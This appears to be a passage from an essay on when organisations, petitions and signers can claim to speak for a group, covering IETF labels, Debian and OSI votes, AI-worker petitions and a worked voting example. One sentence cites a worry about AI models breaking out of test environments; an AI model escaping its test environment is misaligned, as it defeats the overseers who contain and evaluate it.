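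Audiences can also choose a spokesperson for a group. Townsend and Lupin describe cases where others treat a person as speaking for a community, even though neither the person nor the community accepts this and the person's denials don't change it. A well-known researcher at an AI company could easily end up in this position.

### Labels, votes and signatures

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) puts standard wording on its documents so that readers don't mistake one person's proposal for an agreed standard. *RFC Streams, Headers, and Boilerplates* (Halpern, Daigle and Kolkman, 2016) sets out the versions of this wording.

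| Origin of the document | What the label tells readers about its support |
|---|---|
| The IETF, after a call for consensus | It represents the consensus of the IETF community, after public review and approval by the steering group |
| The IETF, without such a call | The steering group approved it |
| A group in the IETF's research counterpart | It represents either the group's consensus or the opinions of one or more members |
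| An independent author | The editor chose to publish it and makes no statement about its value for use |

*RFC Streams, Headers, and Boilerplates* is itself labeled as the consensus of the Internet Architecture Board, a much smaller body than the IETF. Since 2020, the IETF has required rough consensus for everything in its own series, so its new documents no longer need the weaker wording. Some people may still object to a document with the strongest label, because rough consensus does not require unanimity. The label also can't show that a document later became obsolete, so readers have to look up its current status.

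An AI company could easily copy this by adding a line to each safety report, such as "The advisory group recommended this assessment and the chief executive approved it. Staff did not vote on it."

Debian's developers can vote to issue position statements in the project's name. In 2023, they adopted one about European legislation that could make developers of free software liable for faults. In 2021, they voted on whether to comment on Richard Stallman's return to the board of the Free Software Foundation. The options ranged from calling for his removal to supporting him, and about 400 of roughly 1,000 developers took part. They chose to make no public statement. Developers could still sign letters about Stallman as individuals, and Debian's published results showed that the project had not taken a side.

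People who sign a letter often add that they do so "in a personal capacity". The scientists and others who signed the *VIPER Community Letter* (2024), which urged Congress to save a NASA lunar rover, wrote that they "do not represent the views of their academic, government, or commercial institutions". Such a disclaimer makes clear that the signature doesn't reflect a decision by the employer. The employer's name still lends weight to the signature, which is presumably why signers include the name.

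### The definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. In October 2024, it published a definition of open-source AI. To meet it, developers must share a model's weights, its code and detailed information about its training data, but they don't have to share the data itself. OSI argued that developers often can't legally share data such as medical records. Critics replied that nobody can fully study or change a model without its data, much as nobody can properly change a program without its source code.

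The Open Source Initiative (OSI) described the drafting of its Open Source AI Definition as a global community process. It held public meetings, ran an online forum, and had small groups of volunteers examine existing models and vote on which components a developer must share. OSI's board then approved the text. EleutherAI and Mozilla endorsed the definition. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy opposed it as too weak. Meta, whose Llama models didn't qualify, also disagreed with it.

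OSI had clearly decided, and it had consulted widely, but it had no good evidence that open-source developers in general agreed. Nobody surveyed them, and people who join a year-long drafting process differ from those who don't. OSI had some formal authority, in Pitkin's terms, because its members and affiliated organisations vote in elections for its board, but most open-source developers aren't members.

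In OSI's 2025 board election, Kuhn and Richard Fontana, a lawyer, campaigned for repealing the definition. After voting closed, OSI disqualified both for not signing its required board agreement, and it didn't publish their vote counts. Those counts would have given some evidence of how much OSI's own members supported repeal.

In spring 2025, a Debian developer proposed a vote on whether a model can count as free software without its training data, then withdrew the proposal when it became clear that the discussion needed more time. Many Debian developers had strong opinions on the question, but the project had not adopted a position and did not announce one.

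### Calls to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

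A copy of the signatures from that day, in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. It lists Dario Amodei as chief executive of Anthropic, which may have left it unclear whether he was signing for the company. Anthropic made its position clear in its own post, which began "We support this petition". Amodei and Anthropic could each withdraw their support without changing the other's.

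OpenAI also published a statement, which thezvi counts as an endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In the text he quotes, however, OpenAI supports developing such tools but doesn't mention the petition. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, separated his own view from the company's by describing its position on human control of AI and then adding that he strongly agreed.

Sam Altman was less clear about whom he was speaking for when he said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). "We" could mean OpenAI, the industry or society. He has the authority to speak for OpenAI on this subject, but a remark about what may become necessary doesn't commit the company to anything.

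Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed, was glad that this was "consensus across labs", and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that there was "strong consensus". Andrew Trask's comparison of the number of signers with the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn, which thezvi reproduces, doesn't establish that.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
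|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The figure for Google is especially unreliable, because signers included people from other parts of Google, which employs far more than 10,219 people. These percentages are also minimums, since many employees may have agreed with the petition but not seen it on its first day, or not wanted their managers to know. Support at Anthropic could have been anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%. The claim "our members mostly think" may well have been true there, but neither the petition nor the unnamed staff who spoke to Axios in November could show that it was.

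Signatures also go out of date. The July list includes Jacob Coxon at Anthropic and Jasmine Wang at OpenAI, but both had left those companies by mid-October.

Companies can sign letters too. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter from the same month in favour of open-weight models, signed by 235 companies. OpenAI joined later, while Anthropic published a separate position. A company's signature shows that someone with authority approved the text, but not how many employees agree with it. The 235 companies may employ millions of people, not all of whom can be assumed to support the letter.

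### A thousand signatures about Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the statement had more than 1,000 signers by 24 November.

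The signatures don't show what share of any group agrees with the statement. A thousand people could sign it whether 90% or 5% of AI researchers shared the view. Anyone could sign by entering a name and confirming an email address, so the signers don't come from a defined population such as AI researchers or Anthropic's staff. People who disagreed had no way to register it.

The signers' variety is more informative than their number. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that they include Nobel and Turing laureates, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, also signed. This is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic isn't confined to one camp. But Verdon and Soares almost certainly want different remedies,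 and some signers have a commercial interest because they run or founded other AI companies.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has described its role in the statement in two ways. In its newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks write that it led the statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center announced that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Both may be true, but someone reading only the announcement would probably think the Center was one supporter among many. The Center could have written "We organised this statement, and more than 1,000 people have signed it", which would have been much clearer and just as impressive.

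### Forty maintainers and 5,000 members

Suppose the open tool from the invented release has 40 maintainers and a community of 5,000 users and contributors. The maintainers vote on a public statement that developers should let outsiders test a model before publishing its weights. Eighteen vote in favour, seven vote against, and 15 don't vote. Under the project's rules, a statement passes if at least half of the maintainers vote and a majority of the votes cast are in favour.

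| Sentence | May the project publish it? |
|---|---|
| "The project has adopted this position" | Yes, because it followed its own rules |
| "Our maintainers voted 18 to 7 in favour, and 15 did not vote" | Yes |
| "Most of the maintainers who voted support this" | Yes, 72% of them did |
| "Most of our maintainers support this" | No, because only 18 of 40, or 45%, are known to |
| "Our maintainers agree" | No, because seven voted against it |
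| "Our community of 5,000 calls for outside testing" | No, because nobody asked the community |

Each of the 18 can also write "I support this", and each of the seven can write the opposite, without contradicting the project.

The sentence about most maintainers may still be true. If three or more of the 15 who didn't vote agree with the statement, it has majority support. If the project had picked the 25 voters at random, the result would be excellent evidence of a majority, because if only half of the 40 were in favour, a random 25 would include 18 or more supporters only about once in 2,600 times. But maintainers choose whether to vote, and those who think the project should stay out of politics may have ignored the vote.

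Whether the statement passes also depends on the voting rule. If the project required a majority of all maintainers, the statement would need 21 votes, and the same 18 would not be enough. Its supporters could then publish it only under their own names.

The 18 votes come from 0.36% of the community, and maintainers probably differ from ordinary users in how they think about risk. To learn what the community thinks, the project could survey a random sample. With 400 answers, the result would usually be within five percentage points of the true figure, if the people who answer resemble those who don't. If 70% agreed, the project could truthfully write that most of its community supports outside testing. It could also invite objections for a few weeks and publish its replies, which would show that people had a chance to object but not how many agree.

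### Accuracy and influence

A broad claim gets more attention. Legislators have little reason to care what 18 volunteers think, but they might listen to a community of 5,000. Organisers who believe a danger is urgent will be tempted to write "the open-source community demands", and they may feel that mentioning the low turnout only helps their opponents.

An accurate count can also be persuasive. In Gottheimer (2026), *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, a member of Congress backed the petition and described it as signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. It probably mattered more to him that the signers worked on the technology, and that some of them ran the companies, than whether they were a majority.

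Organisers can also gain signatures by asking for less. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts 15 current staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signers, but none of those companies' leaders. Nine months later, more than 1,000 people at the same companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called only for preparing tools. The break-in at Hugging Face must explain some of the increase, but the milder request surely helped. A mild request also helped researchers from rival companies agree on their paper about monitoring models' reasoning.

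The disadvantage is that people may agree on the words without agreeing on what they mean. Soares complained that readers of *Pacing the Frontier* could take "address emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while signers had human extinction in mind. thezvi agrees that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thinks this was right, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Vague wording is fairly harmless when the request is clear, as it was here. It would be a problem if someone later cited the signatures as support for an immediate pause, which, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, many signers don't want.

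An exaggerated claim is also easy to discredit. If the project announced that its 5,000 members demanded outside testing, a few dozen angry users could show that this was false, and journalists would write about the quarrel instead of the proposal. People would then be less likely to listen to the project's next warning. But if the maintainers wrote only that "18 volunteers support outside testing", they would mislead readers by omitting that the project had adopted the position under its own rules. They could instead write, "The project has adopted this position by 18 votes to 7, with 15 maintainers not voting", which is accurate and short enough for a newspaper to quote.
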